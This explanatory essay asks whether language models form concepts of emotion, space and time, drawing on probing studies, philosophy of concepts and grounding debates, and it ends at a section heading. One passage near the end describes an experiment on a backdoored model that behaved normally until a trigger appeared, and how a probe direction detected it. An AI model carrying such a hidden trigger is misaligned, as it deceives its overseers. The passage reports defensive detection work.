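# Do language models form general concepts of emotion, space and time that their training text does not contain?

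## What the question asks

Large language models are programs trained to predict what comes next in a text. They learn from an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. A model trained only on text receives no sights, sounds or bodily sensations. Yet Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew a recognizable map of the world from the numbers that Meta's Llama-2 models compute when they process place names. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found the emotions arranged much as people arrange them.

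Psychologists usually arrange emotions along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated the person is, from relaxed to agitated. Claude's internal patterns for different emotions varied most along an axis that correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The next axis correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The comparison covers the 45 emotions that appear in both the Anthropic list and the human study. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports the same two dimensions in other language models.

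The question is whether the text already contained the map and the ordering, or the model formed them from something else during training. The answer depends a good deal on what "contained" means. None of this settles whether a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their findings do not imply that it does.

### From a sentence to a direction

During training, software splits text such as "After the funeral in Lisbon, Marta began to" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. If the next word in the original document was "cry", the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with that word and adjusts the model's internal settings so that "cry" becomes slightly more probable after those words. It then does the same for the next token. Llama-2 was trained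 this way on 2 trillion tokens. Nobody labels "Lisbon" with a latitude or Marta with an emotion for the model to match.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers. At first the list reflects little more than which token it is, so "Lisbon" starts with much the same list in a travel guide and in an obituary. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer uses it to compute a change, which is added to the list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list at the final "to" can depend on "funeral", five words back. The running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is called an activation. In Llama-2, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

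No single number in that list need stand for "north" or "sad". Researchers look for a direction instead, which is a second, fixed list v of the same length as the activation a. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

score = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

where d is the length of the lists. To see it work, pretend that activations have only three numbers. If "Lisbon" gives (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. Perhaps "Oslo" scores 2.9 and "Nairobi" −0.7. If the scores keep rising with latitude over thousands of place names, the direction carries latitude, and how far an activation lies along it gives an estimate of how far north the place is. The same arithmetic at the word "to" could give the strength of grief in Marta's sentence. Most earlier evidence for directions of this sort, as Gurnee and Tegmark remark, concerned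 yes-or-no properties or categories, whereas latitude and dates vary continuously.

Training might produce such directions because they would help a model predict text. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a model that represents emotion should predict the next words better, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. The benefit is less direct for places. The text after "Lisbon" might go on to the weather, the time difference with New York or the drive to Porto, so a model does best if its activation at the name is useful for whichever of these follows.

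### The claim of 2023

In 2023, two groups of researchers separately argued that models acquire such concepts from text. Li, Su and colleagues (2023), working in psychology, found knowledge of emotions in RoBERTa, an older model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, and showed that interfering with this knowledge made the model worse at inferring emotions (*Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*). Gurnee and Tegmark studied places and dates. They cite two studies from 2021, one by Patel and Pavlick and one by Abdou and colleagues, which had already found that language models' representations reflect some of the structure of space and colour.

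Calling these concepts non-linguistic is a claim about how humans acquire them. A child is afraid before it knows the word for fear, finds its way around a house before it can describe the route, and learns what an hour is partly by waiting through one. Li and colleagues wrote that their model had learned about emotions "in the absence of sensory-motor representations", meaning without seeing faces or feeling a racing pulse. They accepted that language can still convey such concepts, and gave the example of people blind from birth, who know reasonably well which colours resemble which solely from other people's descriptions.

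How much of a concept language can convey seems to vary with the subject. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared language models with people and concluded that language alone may be enough for emotion concepts, but that the models' knowledge of sensory and motor qualities was impoverished. This is slightly surprising because feelings are the standard example of something a person must experience to understand. But people talk and write a great deal about their feelings, and less about physical details such as how hard to grip a jar.

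### Four things "absent from the training data" can mean

On the most obvious reading, the claim that these concepts are absent from the training data is false, because web pages contain many words like "sad" and "afraid", and many years, dates and coordinates. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how often coordinates and street addresses appear in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their training text. They sampled 119,700 documents from three of its releases, used the language model Gemini 1.5 to look for locations in each, and reviewed its output by hand. They estimate that 7.0% of documents contain a pair of coordinates, and that 18.7% contain coordinates, a street address or both. One release holds about three billion documents, so roughly 200 million of them contain coordinates.

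Many of those coordinates are in Google Maps links or in scripts that draw maps, so a developer who reduces pages to readable text before training would lose a large share of them. The training data would still clearly contain latitudes. The interesting claims are narrower, and people use the same phrase for at least four of them.

In one sense, emotions and places are absent from all text, because a document can contain the words "grief" and "Lisbon" but not the feeling or the city. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system that receives only expressions cannot learn this pairing, because intentions are about things outside language. They imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between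 two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus becomes very good at predicting the replies, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not pick one out from a row of objects. Grief and Lisbon are certainly absent from text in this sense, but so is nearly everything else that people write about, which limits how much one can learn from their absence.

In a second sense, the question asks whether a model can work out a particular fact that the text never states, such as where a place is or what a person feels. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides the clearest spatial example. Researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and compass direction between known cities and a "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match any figures the model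 had memorized. No document identified the city. When asked afterwards, the model could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there. The researchers tried five hidden cities, and the model consistently beat their baseline. However, they describe this kind of inference as unreliable across their tasks as a whole, particularly when smaller models learn complex structures. GPT-3.5 also already knew where Paris was, so it had to work out which familiar city the label referred to but did not have to build a map from nothing.

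For emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that evoke a feeling without naming it. In one, a person who has been out of work for 18 months has just received an eviction notice, and the model's activation lies close to the direction for "desperate". In another, a person feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, raises the score for "terrified" in the later layers. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a 2026 conference paper, also removed emotion words from all its input texts. These are good controls against a model that merely reacts to the word "sad", but they remove the word only from the prompt. The training data almost certainly includes thousands of accounts of desperate tenants, many of which use the word "desperate", so the emotion experiments show absence in a weaker sense than the City 50337 experiment does.

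A text can also state many facts without naming the dimension that organizes them. *The Lord of the Rings* gives no latitudes, but Louwerse and Benesh (2012), whom Gurnee and Tegmark cite among their forerunners, found that the language of the books encodes the spatial layout of Middle-earth. (The books do say "north" and "east", so the dimension is unnamed only as a numerical scale.) The corresponding case for emotion is valence, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant. A novelist can write about joy and dread without ever using the term, and the difference will still influence word choice throughout the text. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the two main axes in Claude without supplying human ratings. They used a standard statistical method to find the directions along which the 171 emotion patterns differ most, and compared the result with the ratings afterwards. But they could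 not keep psychology textbooks, which name both axes, out of the training data. The result therefore shows that Claude has a valence axis, but not that the axis formed without being named in the training text.

Finally, the concept may have no word at all. This would be the most striking kind of absence, but it has the least evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of what they call "deflected emotion", in which a character stays outwardly calm when one would expect an emotion such as anger. English has no single word for this, so the researchers coined a label. Fiction contains many examples, so the text lacks the name but not the pattern. For space, Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model might divide the Earth into unnamed regions that follow no country's borders, and locate a city by combining the nearest ones. They also count this possibility as a complication for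 their own results, since many such regions together could be mistaken for a smooth map.

### Two hypotheses that do not cover the ground

Gurnee and Tegmark frame the dispute as a choice between two hypotheses. The first is that a language model is a massive collection of correlations, with no coherent model of the process that produced the text. The second is that training forces the language model to compress a large amount of text, and the most efficient way to do that is to form a compact model of that process, which researchers call a world model. The process includes a world where Lisbon is south of Oslo and people grieve at funerals.

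In Marta's sentence, a store of correlations would make "cry" probable because "funeral" and "cry" often occur near each other. A compact model would first estimate Marta's state, and would use the same estimate to predict whether she answers the phone, how she speaks to her brother, and what she does that evening. The compact model would probably handle combinations that the training text never included better than the store of correlations would.

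Finding a map-like structure in a model does not show which hypothesis is right, because surface correlations in the text may have that structure too. Writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, so a table of which names occur near each other already contains some geography. Earlier researchers used statistics of that kind to recover rough relative positions for a few hundred well-known cities. The emotion result has the same problem. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they do not find the geometry particularly surprising, and that a much simpler system, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, might uncover a similar structure.

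A model might also fall between these cases, representing that Lisbon is in Portugal and Oslo in Norway, but nothing more precise. A researcher who then fitted a direction to the known latitudes could get a passable map with every city at the centre of its country. Such a model would contain organized information about the world, but not the cities' coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves. They claim only that static coordinates are "basic ingredients" of a world model, and say that a full one would also have to represent how things change and what causes what.

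It is also unclear what a compact model would represent. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate the human world model, the simplified picture of the world that people write from, rather than the physical world itself. On this view, a model's map could be coherent and still be a map of what people write about places, with the same gaps and exaggerations. This reading seems especially natural for the emotion results, since valence and arousal already summarize how people rate emotions.

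Bender and Koller's argument does not really belong on either side, although Gurnee and Tegmark cite it for the sceptical one. The octopus in the story could work out an accurate plan of both islands from telegrams alone, but it still couldn't connect the word "coconut" to a coconut. So someone can accept every map in this literature and still deny that models grasp meaning. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) takes the opposing view, that meaning arises from the relationships among concepts and that text can supply those relationships.

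A single model may also behave in both ways. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis and Menis Mastromichalakis (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties that come to mind for abstract concepts such as justice, a task from cognitive science. The models relied too heavily on word associations and listed too few properties related to emotion and inner states. No model's answers correlated with human answers above 0.37, while people's answers correlate with one another above 0.9. When asked instead to rate how far each concept involves emotion and similar categories, the models gave answers much closer to the human ones. They evidently had the knowledge but did not use it as people do when producing words freely.

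Researchers were still asking the basic question in August 2026. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether models can build geographical concepts from text alone. It argues that earlier studies of text-only models each tested only one property of a concept, such as abstraction or grounding.

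## What counts as a concept

Whether a language model has formed a concept of north or of grief depends partly on the meaning of "concept". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use the word in several ways, so a result that establishes a concept in one sense can fall well short of establishing one in another.

### How interpretability researchers use the word

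Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a concept as a "human-understandable description" of some pattern that a model has learned to represent. In much of the work they survey, another language model writes the description. In the best-known example, by Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 described the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that responds more or less strongly to each piece of text. A language model then predicted each neuron's responses from its description alone. The predictions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, for only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. The other neurons may carry no concept, or they may carry something that a short English phrase does not capture. In the second case, it is unclear whether that something counts as a concept under this definition.

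In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the edge of a river, depending on the rest of the sentence, but the concept of a financial institution should stay much the same wherever it appears. They also complain, with good reason, that the literature uses "concept" and "feature" inconsistently.

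The "deflected emotion" that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude involves a character who stays outwardly calm. Under the broader definition, Claude could have had this concept before anyone noticed it, but under the narrower one, it arguably became a concept when the researchers found words for it.

What counts as a concept also affects what it means for one to be missing from the training text. Feldhus and Kopf write that a model "likely cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data", because the frequencies and contexts of words determine which patterns a model learns. Their claim is about patterns, and text can contain a pattern without naming it, as novels do with valence. The claim therefore doesn't rule out a model forming a concept that its training text never names.

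Other researchers tie a concept to a place inside the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes network dissection, a method for finding concepts in single units of image models. Researchers using it start with a list of candidate concepts and pictures in which someone has marked where each one appears, such as the outline of a bird's head. They measure the overlap between the marked area and the area where the unit responds strongly, as a fraction of the total area that the two cover. If the fraction is above a threshold, they say that the unit represents "head". The answer depends on the list, though. When another group allowed logical combinations of the candidates, the best description of a unit could become "(water or river) and not blue", a category that no one would have proposed in advance.

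A concept can also be a direction in a network's activation space. To find one for "stripes", researchers feed the network pictures with and without stripes, fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations, and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Latitude directions and emotion vectors are concepts of this kind, although researchers compute them somewhat differently. Dalvi and colleagues, cited by Feldhus and Kopf, instead treat concepts as clusters of related words, such as names of capital cities. Other researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. They call these items features and label them afterwards. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may have no causal role or may be illusory.

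These usages support different claims. A cluster containing Oslo, Helsinki and Reykjavik has no order, so it could not support the claim that Reykjavik is farther north than Oslo. A direction can rank the three cities from south to north, but it does not specify which cities count as northern. Researchers could find either one in a model without finding the other.

### What philosophers have meant by it

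Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as a concept, and Lovering and Pavlick (2022) acknowledge in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that no single standard exists. The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence sort the main theories into three groups, which treat concepts as mental representations, abilities, or abstract senses.

If concepts are mental representations, then a concept is a particular item in a particular mind, used in thinking somewhat as a word is used in a sentence. To show that a model has a concept, a researcher would have to find the item and show that it affects the model's processing. Most interpretability researchers seem to assume a view like this, usually without saying so.

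If concepts are abilities, then having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw sensible inferences about them. A researcher could establish that a model has this ability from its answers alone. Finding a direction in the model's activations that represents cats would help explain the ability, but it would not add evidence that the model has the concept.

The view that concepts are senses goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand both phrases without realizing this. Frege concluded that each phrase has its own sense, a way of thinking about the planet that many people can share. On this account, a sense exists outside anyone's head, as the number seven does, and thinkers can only grasp it. Llama-2 could then grasp the concept of latitude but not form it. The concept's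 absence from the training data would be unremarkable, because no text could contain it.

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is useful on any of these accounts. It requires that someone who can think that Marta is sad, and who has the idea of being tired, can also think that Marta is tired. If that person can think about Marta's brother too, they can also think that he is sad. A system that could represent sadness only in Marta would not have a concept of sadness. The constraint is hard to test on a language model. Success with common combinations proves little because they probably occur in the training text, and a model may fail on bizarre ones simply because they are bizarre. An informative test therefore needs sensible combinations that hardly anyone has written down.

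Peter Gärdenfors's *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) is the closest match to the maps and emotion axes of the previous section. Gärdenfors represents qualities such as temperature, hue and weight as dimensions of a geometrical space. A concept is a region in such a space, or a set of regions when it involves several kinds of quality at once. For natural concepts he expects the regions to be convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. If x and y are points in the region, so is

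t·x + (1 − t)·y for every t between 0 and 1.

If two shades are both red, then every shade between them is red too. Emotions can be placed on a plane with valence on one axis and arousal on the other, each running from −1 to 1. If (−0.8, 0.7) and (−0.6, 0.9) are both cases of fear, then the midpoint (−0.7, 0.8) should also be a case of fear. But many cases of anger are also unpleasant and agitated, so the regions for fear and anger would overlap heavily. Telling them apart requires at least one more dimension.

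On this view, a concept is a region in a space, and a direction in a model's activations corresponds to a dimension of that space rather than to a concept. "The Arctic", for example, could be a region along a latitude direction. Emotion concepts could likewise be regions along Claude's valence axis, but finding that axis is not the same as finding a concept of fear.

### Turning definitions into experiments

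Lovering and Pavlick tried to make the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts testable. Fodor held that concepts are mental representations that meet five conditions: they act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they combine to form thoughts and more complex concepts, people learn many of them, and two people can share the same one. Lovering and Pavlick derived four tests from these conditions, modelled on the short programs software engineers use to check one function at a time. They left out learning because hardly anyone doubts that neural networks learn.

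The tests used five image models rather than language models. Each picture showed a few simple shapes and had one of 18 names, many of them nonsense words such as "dax" and "blick". The name depended on the layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), the shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and the outline (clean or fuzzy), so "dax" meant horizontal, oval and clean. Three of the models had already been trained on large image collections, and the other two had no prior training. Linear classifiers trained on each model's activations predicted the name and detected the individual properties.

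For the grounding test, the researchers changed only one property of a picture and checked whether the name changed to match. The models were right about 98% of the time. The researchers then made colour a misleading clue, for example by making 99% of the daxes in the training pictures red. When colour no longer predicted the name, the networks with earlier training still scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

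The next test was whether the network represents "vertical" in the same way whatever it is combined with. A detector for layout trained on some of the named classes scored above 99% on new pictures from those classes. On classes left out of its training, it scored about 75% when its training examples of each layout came from one class, and higher when the examples were more varied. In a third test, the detectors for shape and outline still mostly worked after the layout information was removed from the activations, so the properties were at least roughly separable.

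All five networks failed the causal test. Removing the layout information left the layout detector close to guessing, but the classifier that chose the names still distinguished horizontal from vertical pictures far better than chance. The researchers had found a part of the activation that carried the concept, but the naming evidently relied on some other part.

Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The network might represent "horizontal oval" as a separate unit alongside its parts, and that unit might determine the name. Or the removal might have been incomplete, since the method deletes only information that a linear classifier could find, and the main results come from a single round of deletion. More rounds damaged everything, including the properties the researchers wanted to preserve. Across successive layers, they also found that the parts became recognizable before the wholes,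 as one would hope, but mistakes about parts and wholes on individual pictures mostly did not match until the last layer. These results are weak evidence that the networks lack causally active concepts, but much stronger evidence that a detector can succeed without such a concept being present. The same caution applies to a detector for latitude or grief.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) is closer to the experiments on language models. Harding gives three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

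Information has a standard mathematical definition:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one knows the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose half the places in a sample lie north of the equator and half south. The initial uncertainty is then one bit, as in a fair coin toss. If a probe (a small model trained to predict the property from activations) has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new examples, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the hemisphere. A better probe might show that they carry more.

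To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activation so that probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about everything else stay roughly the same, and then checks whether the model does its task worse. Harding shows why the other predictions need to stay the same with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". Suppose that erasing the information about singular and plural made BERT rate the two as equally likely. This could be because BERT uses that information, or because the erasure also scrambled the grammatical structure of the sentence, so that BERT could no longer match the verb to its noun. Harding admits that leaving everything else unchanged is a demanding requirement and expects researchers to relax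 it in practice. She also leaves open how to choose probes that resemble the way the rest of the network uses the activation.

An activation misrepresents a property when it is wrong in a particular instance but belongs to a set that generally tracks the property. If the activations for place names had nothing to do with latitude, they could not misrepresent it, because they would not represent it at all. Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activation, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the answer improves.

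This last condition is controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain neither success nor failure. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes. But information alone has trouble accounting for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On this definition, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one. A representation can be false, so it must involve more than information in Dretske's sense.

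Keeping the condition is also useful in practice. If a model's map puts a city in the wrong place, and its answers about that city are wrong in just the way the map predicts, the answers probably depend on the map. Correct answers are much weaker evidence of this, because the model could have produced them without the map.

### Does a concept need contact with the world?

Even if a model passed all these tests, Bender and Koller would still deny that it understands "Lisbon". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the same worry in 1990 when he asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, so it seems the learner would never find out what any of them stood for.

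Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, because meaning is a link between form and what speakers intend, and form does not reveal this link. Critics have disputed both this account of meaning and the claim that form does not reveal it.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning does not rest on reference, the link between the word and the thing it stands for. "Justice" has no object one could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet people understand both. Another of their examples is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and nobody has considered every such case in advance. Roughly, something is a stamp if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The word's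 meaning lies in these connections to payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. A text-only model can learn many of these connections.

They also doubt that form reveals so little. Human concepts produced the text, so the text carries traces of them, just as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity that helped people work out a theory of it. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often correctly placed the parts of a protein that surround one. They describe this as knowledge of concepts "not explicitly present in its training data". Zinc had presumably affected the protein shapes that AlphaFold learned from. If so, the data contained indirect evidence of zinc, just as a novel contains indirect evidence of valence.

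Piantadosi and Hill's case against reference works well for "justice" and fairly well for "valence". It works less well for "Lisbon", because it seems to matter that the name picks out that particular city. They allow for this by treating reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

A map also shows why relations alone might not be enough. If one flips a map so that east and west change places, every distance between cities stays the same, so a model cannot learn from distances alone which way is east. Text contains further clues, such as that the sun rises in the east and that Portugal faces the Atlantic, but these only connect words to other words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even under inferentialism, the view that meaning lies in a word's role in reasoning, meaning needs some interaction with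 the world to anchor it. A little anchoring may be enough, since Piantadosi and Hill cite Patel and Pavlick's finding that language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their internal structure with that of the real world.

Another reply is that reference matters, but speakers can refer to a thing without having had personal contact with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can talk about it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and a model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference. This is appealing, but it works only if the model counts as taking part in the community's use of the name. A parrot that repeats "Andromeda" presumably does not refer to the galaxy, and Bender and Koller could say that a language model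 is closer to the parrot than to a human speaker.

Part of the confusion is that "grounding" itself has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five. For a model's internal state at the word "Lisbon", they would be roughly as follows:

- Referential grounding connects the state to the city itself.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sights, sounds and movements.
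- Relational grounding connects it to other representations, such as those for Portugal and the Tagus.
- Communicative grounding comes from speakers adjusting to one another until they use the word in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of knowledge about the city.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's worry. They think cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since a model that learns to match pictures with captions might only have connected two kinds of data. They are optimistic about language models, especially ones further trained on human judgements of their answers. This training can favour internal states because they fit the facts and not merely the text, which gives those states a causal history that involves the world. But people often reward an answer because it sounds right, and few raters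 will check the latitude of a small town, so for many facts the connection between the model's states and the world must be quite loose. The argument is weaker still for a model trained only to predict text.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but considers the problem unsolved. In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

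Experiments on maps and emotion spaces measure relational grounding, which is how a model's representations relate to one another. They therefore bear directly on Piantadosi and Hill's claim that models learn conceptual roles. They provide much less evidence about whether a model's internal state at the word "Lisbon" refers to the city.

### Fear and being afraid, latitude and space

The concept of fear is different from fear. A calm reader can understand that a character in a novel is terrified, and an infant can be frightened without having the concept. The concept applies to other people, to the past and to things that never happened. Lovering and Pavlick make the related point that someone who thinks "if it were raining" is using the concept of rain when it is dry.

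So if a direction in a model responds to Marta's grief, to a stranger's grief and to a question about how someone would feel after a death, that is evidence that the model has a concept of grief, but not that it grieves. Even if a model had feelings, they wouldn't amount to concepts. For example, a state that arose only when the model itself faced a threat, not when a character did, might look more like an emotion, but it would be poor evidence that the model understood fear in general.

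Storing latitudes is likewise much less than having a concept of space, since even a spreadsheet can hold the latitude of every city in Europe. Someone with the concept knows that if Oslo is north of Lisbon then Lisbon is south of Oslo, that a place can lie between two others, and that the distance between two places is the same in both directions. They can also apply these ideas to a kitchen or to a town they have just invented. Similarly, a model could store the year every famous person died without representing that causes come before effects or that a decade is longer than a week.

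### Five tests for the evidence

The five tests below add two requirements to Harding's three conditions. No single author proposes all five together, and the grouping is only a convenient way to compare experiments that measured different things.

| Test | What it requires | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can recover the property from activations on examples it has not seen. | Harding's information condition |
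| General across contexts | The same direction or detector works in new settings without refitting. | Lovering and Pavlick; Barez and colleagues |
| Used by the model | Changing the representation changes the model's output in the expected way and leaves unrelated abilities alone. | Harding; Lovering and Pavlick |
| Able to be wrong | The representation can be mistaken about a particular case, and correcting it improves the answer. | Harding |
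| Combinable with other concepts | It joins freely with other concepts, including in combinations that the text is unlikely to contain. | Evans; Lovering and Pavlick |

The list omits grounding because these experiments do not measure it. The number of tests a concept has to pass depends on the theory of concepts. If concepts are mental representations, it matters a great deal whether the model uses the direction that a researcher has found. If they are abilities, only generality and combination are essential, and a researcher can test both without looking inside the model. A finding can also partly pass a test, for instance by generalizing to new cities but not to new languages.

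In the previous section's imaginary example, Oslo scored 2.9, Lisbon 1.6 and Nairobi −0.7 on a "north" direction. That direction is decodable if its scores also predict the latitudes of places that weren't used to find it. This is the easiest test to pass, and a direction that placed every city at the centre of its country would do fairly well on it.

To check generality, a researcher could keep the direction fixed and change the text. The score for Lisbon should stay about the same in a news report, a recipe and a sentence in Portuguese, and when the text mentions only "the Portuguese capital". A harder test would describe a house with a study at the north end and a kitchen at the south end. The two rooms have almost the same latitude, so a direction that fails to separate them may still represent the latitude of cities, but it does not represent north in general.

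Testing for use means changing the activation. In the three-number example, the activation a for Lisbon was (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction v was (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. One can remove the north component by subtracting the score times the direction:

a − 1.6v = (2, −1, 0.5) − (0.96, 0, 1.28) = (1.04, −1, −0.78)

The new score is 0.624 − 0.624 = 0. If the model uses this direction, its answers about whether Lisbon is north of Nairobi should now be less accurate, but it should still give the right language for Lisbon. Alternatively, adding 1.3v to the original activation raises Lisbon's score to Oslo's 2.9, and the model's descriptions of Lisbon might then include long, dark winters. If nothing changes, there are at least two possible explanations, as with the horizontal ovals. The model may not use latitude for this task, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

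Rome is a good case for the fourth test. It lies slightly farther north than New York, although many people assume the opposite because its winters are milder. Suppose a model scores Rome below New York and answers that New York is farther north. If raising Rome's score to the correct value also corrects the answer, the model relied on the direction, and the direction misrepresented Rome. If the model answers correctly despite the wrong score, it must have got the answer some other way.

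Combination would require the model to use north together with other ideas. It should be able to identify the northernmost of three obscure villages, determine whether that village is also the highest, and work out what would change if Nairobi were as far north as Oslo. It should also be able to follow a route that goes north and then east, and removing the north component should not affect its ability to use east. The best questions are ones that nobody is likely to have written down. A model can answer "Is Norway north of Italy?" from memory, but very few documents compare a particular village in Portugal with a particular village in Kenya.

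## How a concept is read out of a model and tested

To tell whether a model represents a concept such as latitude or grief, a researcher needs to find something in its activations that varies with that concept. Most of the evidence about emotion, space and time comes from four methods. Each starts by running texts through the model and saving the activation at a chosen layer and token. The methods differ in whether they need labels and in which claims their outputs can support.

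### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a labelled quantity from an activation. For latitude, the input is a table A, with one row for each place name and one column for each of the d numbers in an activation, together with a column Y of true latitudes. The probe consists of d weights, W, and its predictions are AW. Gurnee and Tegmark found the weights by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

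The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights times a number λ. It penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit oddities in a few examples. The expression on the right gives the weights that minimize the sum of the two terms (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix). Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out each training example in turn and checking how well a probe fitted to the rest predicted it.

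The output is a direction, plus a score for the probe's predictions on new places. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the mean latitude every time. A poor score is hard to interpret, because the information might be missing or might be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. With a good score, the worry is that the researcher gave the probe the right answers during fitting, so the probe may have supplied some of the structure itself.

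### Differences of averages

A simpler method takes some texts with a property and some without it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

Suppose that activations have only two numbers. "She wept at the graveside" gives (4, 1), "He couldn't bear to open her letters" gives (2, 3), and "The bus leaves at nine" gives (0, −2). A researcher labels the two sad texts as grief and the bus text as calm. The grief average is (3, 2), so

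v = (3, 2) − (0, −2) = (3, 4)

This vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text, "Marta sat in her brother's empty room", gives (2, 1), and its projection onto the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The grief texts project to 3.2 and 3.6, and the bus text projects to −1.6. The halfway point between the two group averages is 0.9, so Marta's text, at 2.0, falls on the grief side.

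v contains every difference between the groups, including unintended ones. Both grief texts are about people and the calm one is about a bus, so (0.6, 0.8) may be a direction for people rather than grief. If a cheerful sentence about Marta's birthday also scored 2.0, that would suggest it is. For the emotion vectors in Claude, the researchers averaged over many stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for the other emotions, which should cancel much of what the stories have in common.

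A direction can also detect something very well without being specifically about it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its prompt. The researchers computed a direction from examples of an assistant answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. None of these examples contained the trigger, yet a prompt with the trigger scored higher along the direction than an ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of prompt being so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them.

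### Principal component analysis

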